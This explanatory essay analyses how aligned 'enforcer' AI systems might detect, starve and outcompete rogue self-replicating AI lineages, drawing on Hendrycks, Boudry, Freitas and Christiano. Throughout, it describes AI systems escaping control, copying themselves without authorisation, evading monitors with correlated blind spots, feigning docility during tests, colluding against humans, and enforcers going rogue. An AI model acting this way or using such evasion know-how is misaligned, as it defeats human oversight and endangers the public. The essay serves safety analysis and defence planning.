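# Aligned AI systems policing and outcompeting unconstrained AI replicators

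## What it means for AI systems to police other AI systems

Policing AI with AI is a proposed defence against AI systems that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. The proposal is to maintain a large, well-funded population of aligned AI systems, which reliably act as their legitimate human principals intend, even when nobody is watching. Some of these systems would find the uncontrolled ones, cut off their access to computers and money, and shut them down. The others would help by holding hardware and doing paid work that uncontrolled systems would otherwise get.

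In his essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that is close to building very powerful AI and worries about less cautious rivals. One use he considers for Magma's aligned systems is helping governments and international bodies detect and defend against unaligned systems that those rivals release.

Deterrence works only on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that an uncontrolled AI would fit that description. Shutting the AI down may not work either. Once an agent starts replicating beyond its original machines, "there is no single off switch", according to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Defenders would have to remove the copies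 machine by machine, faster than the agent can copy itself, which is the main reason for giving the work to other software.

### Weights, agents, copies and lineages

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and the file can be copied exactly. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, browsing, sending messages and keeping notes. Each running instance of an agent is a copy, and a great many copies can run at once. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem.

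An AI agent can replicate without copying its model's weights. It can copy only its instructions, notes and code, and have each copy pay a company to run the model over the internet. Such a copy stops working when the company closes its account. An agent that holds stolen weights or runs on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can't be stopped this way, because it doesn't depend on such a company.

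An AI lineage is an AI system together with the copies and modified successors that descend from it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent allowed to copy itself to split up a large job. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them, and a small fraction of copies begin to spawn outside the authorised environment. If these copies keep running and copying themselves outside the control of any person or organisation, they form a rogue lineage. An enforcer AI is an aligned AI system whose task is to detect, starve or shut down rogue lineages. The wider term replicator covers anything that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves, including viruses, insects, computer worms and AI agents.

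### Why the unrestrained might spread faster

The worry about rogue lineages is partly evolutionary. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) take from the biologist Richard Lewontin three conditions under which natural selection occurs, even among things that aren't alive: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and different variants multiply at different rates.

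AI systems vary because many developers train many models and users then adapt them. Models inherit traits through ordinary business practice, as developers build new models on their most successful old ones and rivals imitate them. Agents that create their own successors can pass on traits more directly, by giving them weights, code, instructions and stored notes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that a successor can also inherit what its parent learned while running, which is an advantage over biological evolution. Some models multiply more than others because people run more copies of the ones they find useful. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an AI system may also propagate more if it can act autonomously or make its own deactivation less likely.

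Restraint can be a handicap in this competition. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. In Lo and Zhao's formula for the handicap, an instance that spends everything it earns on replication finances *m* new instances in an ordinary cycle of training and deployment, while an aligned instance, which spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to humans, finances *m*(1 − *c*). This fraction is a form of alignment tax, the speed, money or capability that a system gives up in order to stay aligned. Even a small tax compounds. If *c* is 10% and the two groups start out equal, the aligned group is about one-eighth the size of the other after twenty cycles.

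In the same model, humans could reverse the result by rewarding good behaviour with extra resources worth a fraction *B* of an instance's normal yield. The reward reaches an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one, by mistake, with probability 1 − *s*. In an ordinary cycle, the aligned instances multiply at least as fast as the self-directed ones if (2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*. If the judges are right 90% of the time and the tax *c* is 10%, the reward has to be at least 12.5% of yield. If they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough. Lo and Zhao model rewards rather than the pursuit of self-directed instances, but enforcers face a similar constraint, because removing copies helps aligned AI only to the extent that they remove the right ones.

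People disagree about whether any of this yet amounts to dangerous evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers present AI domesticated because people with foresight choose which systems to multiply, and they can choose docile ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects humans to decide, at least at first, which lineages receive computing resources. Boudry does grant that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

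Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the paper Boudry was answering. They separated "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They are less comfortable with breeder scenarios than Boudry is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) objects that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, which limits the search for rare catastrophic failures, and cites experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation.

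Policing is a plan for the ecosystem case, in which somebody has lost the control over reproduction that breeders have. It would try to restore that control from outside. Müller's group wants human control of AI reproduction to be absolute and complete, arguing that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is a difficulty for policing, which begins after control has already failed once. The copies that survive enforcement will tend to be those the enforcers are worst at catching, and the next generation descends from them.

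### Detecting, starving, shutting down, outcompeting

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between the capabilities of tracking down a rogue AI, limiting its spread and resources, and shutting it down. Defenders could be good at one of these and incapable of another.

Detection means finding out which hardware a rogue lineage is running on, and the paper warns that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, and identifies twelve kinds of observable trace based on interviews with 14 practitioners. Activity at an inhuman pace is a poor clue because it is easy to mimic. Unexpected replication across cloud infrastructure is a valuable clue, but outsiders can seldom see it without regulatory access. The most reliable clue, according to the report, is traffic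 to the few companies that run frontier models for customers, because an agent that relies on a hosted model must contact one of them. This clue becomes less useful as agents move to their own hardware. The methods were also untested when the report came out in June 2026, since no one had yet confirmed a real case of an AI system outside human control.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that AI monitors built on one underlying model share its blind spots, so adding more copies doesn't help catch what that model misses. The paper analyzes finance, but the point should hold more widely. Even partly correlated errors limit the benefit of adding monitors. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors cuts the variance of the error to 37% of a single monitor's, and averaging a thousand cuts it only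 to about 30%. A large population of enforcers therefore needs some variety, which makes it harder to vouch for every member.

Starving a rogue lineage means denying it the computers, money, accounts and network access it needs to run and copy itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks autonomous replication into making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. Defenders can interfere with each of these without knowing where any particular copy is. Banks and cloud companies can look for unusual billing and purchasing patterns, enforcer AI can search for software vulnerabilities and get them repaired before a rogue lineage exploits them, and governments can campaign against cooperating with rogue systems.

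*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down a dangerous AI as relatively straightforward while it is confined to datacentres, where an operator can cut the power. Once the AI has spread beyond them, according to the paper, shutdown may not be feasible at all. The options it suggests for research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area. Those measures would also affect everyone else in the area, and any enforcer AI running there.

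Aligned AI systems can police rogue lineages indirectly by outcompeting them. A rogue lineage that has to earn money would compete for customers with aligned systems that can sign contracts, hold bank accounts and offer guarantees. If the aligned systems win those customers and bid up the price of hardware, the rogue lineage grows slowly even when nobody is looking for it. This works best against a lineage that trades honestly, because one that runs on stolen computing power or money doesn't need customers and bears no alignment tax.

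### When a rogue lineage dies out

The reproduction number, R, a measure from epidemiology, puts these routes on a common scale. It is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before it is removed, and it equals the copying rate multiplied by the survival time. A copy that makes one new copy a week and survives for two weeks has R = 2, and ten generations later its line has about a thousand members. If defenders cut its survival time to half a week, R falls to 0.5. A hundred copies then leave fifty successors, those leave twenty-five, and the lineage dies out.

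A rogue lineage's survival depends on how often it copies itself and on the removal rate, the fraction of running copies that defenders shut down per unit of time. Removing about 7% of copies each day gives them an average life of two weeks, and removing 29% gives half a week. A lineage that copies itself weekly stops growing when defenders remove 14% a day. Starving and outcompeting the copies can slow copying. If it slows to once a fortnight, removing 7% a day is enough to stop growth. Defenders who are poor at finding copies can therefore partly compensate by making copying harder.

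Pushing R below 1 finishes off a lineage, though not necessarily the problem. Cadotte models a rogue population in which each member leaves *b* successors on average, with *b* below 1, while *F* newcomers escape from legitimate use in every generation:

U(t+1) = *b* U(t) + *F*

Every lineage in this model eventually dies out, but new escapes keep the population at about *F*/(1 − *b*). With ten escapes per generation, that is about twenty rogue copies if *b* = 0.5 and a hundred if *b* = 0.9. If the legitimate population keeps growing and a constant share of it escapes, the number of rogue copies grows just as fast, however promptly the enforcers deal with each one. Cadotte concludes that a defender has to limit new escapes as well as the survival of old ones. Assuming a fixed *b* favors the defenders, because selection among the surviving copies would tend to raise it.

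The model helps distinguish eradication from containment. Eradication removes every copy, so control measures can end, whereas containment only keeps numbers low, so the measures and their costs continue indefinitely. Eradication is stable only if nothing starts the process again, and it is rare even against diseases. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. With open-weight models in circulation and new agents starting up every day, containment looks like the more realistic reading of the strategy.

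### Four questions

Whether policing could work depends on the answers to four questions, and the history of computer worms, pest control and AI provides evidence on each.

Defenders need enough resources to remove replicators faster than new copies appear, and they must do this mostly on machines that belong to other people. A large budget helps less if the law or a foreign border keeps defenders from reaching those machines.

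Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on the offense–defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives attackers the advantage in rare, irreversible disasters but allows that defenders may have it in ordinary incidents. Commenters on *Six thoughts on AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disagree in a similar way. One pictures a world with a small misaligned fraction, where some detection will always be necessary. Another replies that anyone who claims aligned AI could defend against every dangerous technology bears a very high burden of proof.

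To contain rogue AI systems indefinitely, the defenders must stop every lineage that escapes, and past enforcement will have selected for lineages that are better at evading it. A single lineage could undo a long record of successful containment if it stays hidden and its R rises above 1, meaning that each copy produces more than one new copy on average.

Enforcer AIs may not stay loyal. An enforcer needs wide access to other people's computers, the means to disable software on them, and probably permission to copy itself in an emergency. If it slipped out of control, it would start with advantages that no ordinary rogue lineage has. Testing for loyalty has the same problem that Lo and Zhao found with human control in general. When evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

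## Hendrycks's coalition of cooperative AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposes that cooperative AI systems band together to restrain selfish ones. He calls this coalition an AI "Leviathan", after the sovereign power in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy, and thinks it may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious. Most of the paper explains why such a coalition would be needed, but the same reasons also raise doubts about whether it would stay on the side of humans.

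### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that competition may mean natural selection, rather than the wishes of designers, determines which AI systems become common, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish even if many developers build considerate ones.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's information, such as its code or habits, at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require a motive. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs mates sooner and leaves more offspring, though it knows nothing about genes. In the same sense, an AI behaves selfishly if it becomes so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off.

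Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so the only open question is how strong the selection will be. It will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones and if competition is intense. He expects the competition to come from firms. A firm that delegates more work to AI saves money, so its rivals have to follow. People stop checking the AI's work after months without needing to correct it. Agents with looser limits get more done, so other firms copy them. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and a generation could take minutes.

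Hendrycks supports the step from biology to software with an equation by George Price that describes how a trait spreads. Let *z* be how selfish each system is and *w* the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next, average selfishness changes by

[Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of successors. The covariance is positive if the more selfish systems leave more successors. The other term, E(*w*Δ*z*), measures how successors differ from their parents, so it includes any retraining that makes them gentler. The equation applies to anything with successors, but it doesn't settle whether the covariance is positive. Most of the disagreement about Hendrycks's argument is over that sign.

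### Why cooperation may leave humans out

Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the usual mechanisms behind it would protect humans. One is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who can benefit them in return, either directly or through a good reputation. This would protect humans only as long as they have something to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, which can do little for them.

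Cooperation can also arise through kinship. A tendency to help relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. Two copies of one model are almost perfectly related, so a tendency to help each other spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. An AI and a human have an *r* close to zero, so hardly any benefit to the human is large enough for the tendency to spread. Kinship would therefore make AI systems favour one another. Competition between groups has a similar effect, because a group of AI systems that supports humans who contribute nothing would tend to lose to a group without them.

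AI systems might instead conclude through reasoning that they should treat humans well. Hendrycks replies that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI systems choose to act on them. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of all three would be about one in three.

Hendrycks's analysis leaves out the possibility that AI systems which learned to help humans while humans were useful might keep helping them afterward. Dispositions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and people protect some animals that offer them nothing. But if helping humans leaves these systems with fewer successors and selection is strong, the habit should become rarer.

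### The AI Leviathan

The remedy comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human groups. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the rest. Humans often avoided this because weaker individuals joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them, and because weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. In Hendrycks's version, many AI systems with different goals, together with the humans who agree to let the coalition represent them, give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order.

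The coalition's members would need to cooperate openly, so that each can see whether the others are keeping to the agreement. They would also need to recognise defectors and have some equivalent of weapons to disable systems that may have few weaknesses. Hendrycks wants people to build the technical foundations early. The internet, by contrast, began as an academic tool without much thought for security, and decades of patches haven't fixed that.

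The coalition needs enough combined power, and its number of members is a poor guide to that. A Leviathan works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others together, and Hendrycks warns that power is often very unevenly distributed. If the second-strongest of 100 agents has half the power of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on, the strongest holds about 19% of the total and the others can restrain it. If the second instead has a quarter of the strongest's power and the third a ninth, the strongest holds over 60%, and adding more weak members to the coalition won't help. Copying makes the condition harder to meet, because a thousand copies of one model that act together amount to a single strong agent.

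The coalition has to be stronger than any defector, and it also has to stop selfish systems from gaining a reproductive advantage. If a cooperative system leaves one successor per generation and a selfish one leaves 1.2, the coalition would have to remove about 17% of selfish systems before they reproduce to cancel their advantage. If policing also reduces its members' own reproduction by 5%, the figure rises to 21%. Above that level, the covariance between selfishness and reproductive success in Price's equation turns negative, and selfishness becomes rarer.

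Such a calculation assumes that all selfish systems are equally easy to catch. Hendrycks gives reasons to doubt this. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because many aggressive people behave well when they might get caught. Volkswagen similarly programmed its cars to pollute less during emissions tests. A Leviathan might catch mostly the careless defectors and leave the careful ones to multiply.

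Hendrycks also warns that the members could collude against humans, or that the whole coalition could fail at once, so a Leviathan replaces the risk from a single agent with risks to the entire system. He therefore wants the coalition to depend on humans, and compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic matter they produce. Humans would have less to offer than coral does, so they would have to impose the dependence artificially, for instance by designing AI systems that can't function properly unless humans are doing well. Hendrycks expects selection to work against such a restriction and suggests it mainly as a short-term measure.

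These dangers follow from his earlier argument. Reciprocity and kinship would help the members cooperate with one another, but he expects them to leave humans out. A coalition of near-identical copies might be the easiest to hold together, but its members would also find it easiest to collude. A coalition whose members had different goals would be safer but harder to organise. Hendrycks says only that it is plausible that such a group would be less risky than a single powerful AI.

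### Breeding and wild selection

Boudry and Friederich give a longer, academic version of Boudry's view that present AI is domesticated in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Selfishness usually results from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

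Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix. He argues that the people selecting AIs are under competitive pressure themselves, so a developer who selects for docility at the expense of performance may lose to one who doesn't. By the time a bad trait appears, people may also rely on the system too much to withdraw it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition hasn't made every risky technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, governments regulate it and accidents are expensive. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that its workings are harder to understand, but they add that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. The comparison with aviation is weaker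 for faults that are less visible than a plane crash, because customers can't avoid an AI whose bad behaviour nobody has noticed.

An AI that understands how people select it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They argue that natural selection could produce it only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. They don't rule out deceptive AI that arises in some other way. An enforcer would have to deal with deceptive AI whatever its origin.

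Boudry and Friederich do share Hendrycks's worry about AI systems that reproduce without supervision, as rogue lineages do. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off after many generations of competing for resources. Even then, the systems might plan their own successors instead of evolving blindly. A lineage also needs variation to evolve, and they note that most computer viruses have none. A rogue agent that copied its weights exactly could still give each copy different notes and instructions.

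The dispute therefore affects how much policing the Leviathan would have to do. If Hendrycks is right, ordinary commerce keeps producing selfish systems, and the Leviathan has to restrain many at once. It mainly faces occasional escapes if Boudry and Friederich are right, and careful developers can keep those rare.

### Cowen's request for a model

In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many suitable ones. He names two assumptions that such a model should include. The first is that humans will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that humans can offer AI systems contracts that tie rewards to results. In standard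 economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can then produce the best outcome its employer could hope for. An agent that dislikes risk works less hard, and if it stops working altogether, people stop investing in it.

Both assumptions push the covariance in Price's equation towards zero or below. Hendrycks would probably start his reply with how much buyers can observe. He lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread, so a model would have to specify how well people can tell the two apart. Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards does this. Contracts raise a similar problem, because someone must be able to enforce them against the AI.

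Cowen limits both assumptions to an early period, much as Hendrycks limits reciprocity to the time when humans are useful. They may therefore disagree more about when the pressure starts and how strong it is than about its direction. Cowen has good reason to object to the probability of doom above 80% that he attributes to Hendrycks, because a verbal argument can show that a pressure exists but can't establish a number like that. Researchers have since built formal selection models, several of them in 2026.

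### Active shields against self-copying machines

The nearest precursor of the Leviathan is Drexler's proposal for "active shields" against self-replicating nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he warned that microscopic replicators could spread and destroy the biosphere within days. The shields would be automated defences whose own tiny machines would attack dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits his book with the first discussion of safeguards for such replicators.

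Later writers argued over whether the defenders would have to copy themselves too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought defence would still require self-replicating machines, according to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* says this is because a shield that couldn't copy itself couldn't keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers. It also reports the objection by Bill Joy and others that the shield would itself be a danger. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal".

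Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how much warning defenders would get. If heat and distance didn't matter, a single machine that reproduced every 100 seconds could convert the biosphere in about two hours. But building each kilogram of machines would release roughly 100 megajoules of heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere. Faster ones would warm the planet more, so defenders would notice them sooner.

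Airborne replicators powered by sunlight would leave less time. In Freitas's example, they reproduce about every 46 minutes, block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and block all of it 3.5 hours later. Because growth is exponential, a population with replication time *τ* takes *τ* ln(1/*f*) to grow from a fraction *f* of its final size to the whole. Detecting the replicators when their population was a million times smaller than at the 1% point would only increase the warning time from 3.5 hours to about 14.

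Freitas's defence uses machines that can't copy themselves. They would be launched from a million sites, with 88 kilograms at each, and would sweep the entire atmosphere with fine nets in about 24 hours. This is longer than either warning time, but the replicators stop growing exponentially once they shade one another. That gives the defenders a chance to catch up, but only if the machines are ready beforehand.

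According to Freitas, defenders have three advantages while an attacker is still multiplying. They can prepare large forces in advance, they can concentrate on attacking while the replicators also have to reproduce and hide, and destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. He also estimates that if a defender needs time *t* to find and disable one replicator, stopping a population of *N* replicators from growing requires at least (*t*/*τ*)*N* defenders of the same size. He expects *t* to be much shorter than *τ*, so a small force would usually be enough.

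### What carries over to software

If a rogue lineage doubles every week and defenders first notice it at 1% of the computers it could eventually occupy, they have less than seven weeks before it occupies them all, or less than seven days if it doubles daily. Better detection helps, but slowing the copying helps more, because the warning time for any exponentially growing population is proportional to its doubling time.

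Freitas's formula for the number of defenders also applies to AI replicators, though his optimism about it may not. Software can copy itself quickly, while finding a copy on somebody else's computer and getting permission to remove it can take days. If an enforcer needs one day to remove a rogue copy, and a rogue copy reproduces every six hours, the defenders need about four enforcers for every rogue copy. Preparation is therefore at least as valuable as it was for Freitas. If people reserved computing power in advance, they could start many enforcers at once without allowing any of them to copy itself.

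His other two advantages are less certain. A rogue copy that has to earn money, hide and reproduce has more to do than an enforcer, but one running on stolen computers doesn't have to earn money. Destroying AIs isn't clearly easier than creating them either, since copying an AI takes little effort once the hardware is available.

The heat limit doesn't carry over to AI. A rogue copy uses electricity like any other program, so its heat wouldn't give it away, and physics doesn't require it to spend 20 months spreading. The supply of suitable computers and the speed of network connections would limit its growth instead. Freitas does consider replicators that stay cool to avoid detection or multiply quietly before they attack, but his calculations assume fixed designs. A capable AI could study the defence and change its plans. For this reason, Hendrycks contrasts AI with the radiation from a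 nuclear accident, which doesn't spread deliberately.

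## Christiano's argument that the better-resourced side keeps its lead

A rogue AI that can change its plans may find strategies that nobody prepared for. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gives a general argument that this might not matter much, because aligned AI could find and use the same strategies. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. Christiano argues that if the humans can use their resources about as well as the unaligned AI uses its own, they should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

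Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence. If this is true, rogue lineages that start small would stay small relative to everyone else even if nobody removed them, which would make the enforcers' job much easier.

### Copying in games

Mathematicians use the term "strategy-stealing" for a short proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player can therefore at least draw, though the proof doesn't provide a strategy for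 doing so.

Christiano's version rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, players divide a fixed total and the rules treat all of them alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players form an alliance against the last. If they know the last player's strategy, each of the 99 can follow it independently. All 100 players then expect the same payoff, so the alliance expects 99% of the total. Against a larger opposition, an alliance with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can form *k* − 1 groups the size of the opposition, have each group copy the opposition's strategy, and expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total.

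The alliance doesn't have to coordinate better than its opponents, because each group acts on its own. Taylor thinks this matters because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition shouldn't count on keeping shared plans secret.

The theorem gives a modest majority less protection than a large one. Suppose five players have a dollar each and choose either red or blue. Everyone who picks the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who pick the rarer colour split the money. Two allies who choose different colours will take money from the other three, whatever the three choose. The three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves them with $2.50 of their original $3. They make up 60% of the players but finish with 50% of the money, which is the minimum the theorem guarantees an alliance of that size. An alliance of 99% of the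 players is guaranteed 99% of the money.

Taylor's main reservation is that real strategies depend on circumstances. For example, a company can't copy a thief by stealing from itself. It would have to copy the thief's general method of turning a situation into resources, and *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* leaves open how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the majority knows the minority's strategy. Defenders facing a hidden rogue lineage often won't know its strategy, though aligned AI of similar ability might work it out independently.

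### What humans would be copying

Christiano's claim is about "flexible" influence, by which he means influence that humans can use later, once they have worked out what they want. Most ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. If an unaligned AI can make money from a certain kind of business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the money to its principals. A majority can also copy a minority's habit of favouring partners who share its values, but the minority can't do the same in return because it has fewer such partners.

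Other strategies are hard to copy because they promote one particular outcome. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that an unaligned AI has a specific final goal, whereas an aligned AI is waiting for humans to settle theirs, so the two can't use exactly the same planning procedure. Christiano answered that he is assuming good plans for reaching a specific long-term goal can be turned into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

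Wei Dai also found the word "assumption" misleading, because much of the discussion was about whether people should try to make the claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant the claim as a premise for other arguments, but he agreed that the research goal could use a better name. Treating the claim as a goal is more useful for anyone planning to police rogue AI, because it gives a list of advantages that unaligned AI might have, each of which defenders would have to remove or offset with extra resources.

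### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, beginning with the difficulty of alignment itself. Gaining influence will increasingly depend on building AI systems that gain it. If aligned systems are slower or more expensive to build, humans face a disadvantage, called an alignment tax, that their rivals avoid. Similar problems arise when people hand power to later generations, whose values may differ, or to organisations that pursue their own interests. An unaligned AI also faces these problems, because the successors it builds may not share its goals.

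Humans are also physically fragile. An AI that doesn't need humans could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Aligned AI has to protect its principals from this, and it can't make the same threat against software. Christiano suggests that, in the worst case, some humans could go into storage until it was safe to revive them, though he doesn't expect this to be necessary. He adds that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure.

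A related weakness is that an aligned AI does what its principals want, so a rival can redirect it by manipulating them. People can't fully prevent this if they want to keep talking to one another and using the internet. Persuasion may also work better for some messages than for others, in which case an aligned AI couldn't succeed just by using its rival's techniques to argue for something else.

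Bargaining can favour whichever side has less to lose. A government that cares about millions of lives may make large concessions to avoid a disaster, while an AI that cares only about, say, producing as much of some object as possible has no comparable weakness. So each side's share of the final bargain may differ from its share of resources.

A minority may also welcome gambles that a majority would refuse. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's influence can take an action that is equally likely to destroy everything or to raise its share to 10%. Its expected share rises from 1% to 5%, while everyone else's falls from 99% to 45%. The majority gains nothing by copying the gamble, because it already has nearly all the influence. Of the exceptions to Christiano's argument, this one matters most if destroying things is easier than protecting them.

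Unaligned AI systems might also coordinate more easily than humans, especially if they are copies of one another. Christiano adds a more speculative exception about simulated worlds, and ends by noting that people care about things other than the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to long-run influence, and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total devoted to it.

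Christiano thinks a difference in patience gives unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai wasn't reassured, since even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value for humanity. In the same exchange, Christiano described another failure that he thought belonged in the essay, in which people who could have kept their resources out of the competition might give them to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Such donations would make it harder to cut off a rogue AI lineage's resources.

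Wei Dai's deeper objection concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept human correction. Humans make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. An AI that defers to them would then lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could follow broad instructions, such as making money while keeping its owner in control, and could use everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having. Wei Dai suspected him of relying on narrow instructions when arguing that such systems are safe and broad ones when arguing that they are competitive. Christiano denied this, saying the narrow versions were only steps in training a more capable system.

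Enforcer AIs face the same choice. A general instruction to remove rogue copies would let them act without waiting for approval, but it would make it harder for people to tell whether a particular removal was justified.

### The race in numbers

A simple growth model shows how much these advantages matter. Let *R* be the resources of all rogue lineages and *A* the resources of the aligned side. Suppose they grow exponentially at rates *g*ᵣ and *g*ₐ, while defenders remove rogue resources at rate *h*. After *t* years, the odds of rogue against aligned resources are

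*R*(*t*)/*A*(*t*) = [*R*(0)/*A*(0)] × exp((*g*ᵣ − *g*ₐ − *h*)*t*)

If rogue lineages start with a millionth of the aligned side's resources and have a growth advantage of 0.5 a year, the ratio of their resources to the aligned side's rises by about 65% annually. If nobody removes any rogue resources, the two sides reach parity after ln(1,000,000)/0.5 years, or about 28. The rogue lineages hold less than 1% of the total for the first 18 of those years, so a government could easily regard them as a minor nuisance for most of the time it has to respond.

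A removal rate of 0.5 a year would cancel the advantage and keep the odds at one in a million indefinitely. On its own, that rate would eliminate about 39% of rogue resources in a year. At a rate of 0.6, the odds would take about seven years to halve, which would be slow for eradication but adequate for containment.

The growth advantage affects the result more than the starting odds do. Making the rogue side ten times smaller at the start delays parity by only 4.6 years, whereas halving its growth advantage delays it by 28 years. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats the size of this advantage as an open question. Its central estimate is that neither cooperative nor uncooperative AI has an advantage, but the range is wide in both directions. At the central estimate, the odds would stay the same even without policing, as strategy-stealing predicts. Towards the end of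 the range that favours uncooperative AI, enforcers would have to work continuously just to keep the odds constant.

The same alignment tax also lets rogue systems catch up sooner when everything grows faster. Suppose rogue resources double every year and the tax makes the aligned side's growth rate 10% lower. Starting with a millionth of the aligned side's resources, rogue lineages would need about 200 years to reach parity. If their resources doubled every month, they would need about 17 years. Removal rates that seem adequate in a slow-growing economy could therefore be far too low in one where AI systems build more AI systems.

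The formula assumes smooth growth, but theft causes sudden jumps. If a rogue lineage with a millionth of the aligned side's resources seized a large computer cluster and grew a thousandfold, the time it needed to reach parity would immediately fall from 28 years to 14. A removal rate of 0.5 would then hold it at a thousandth of the aligned side's resources, but getting it back down to a millionth would require a much higher rate.

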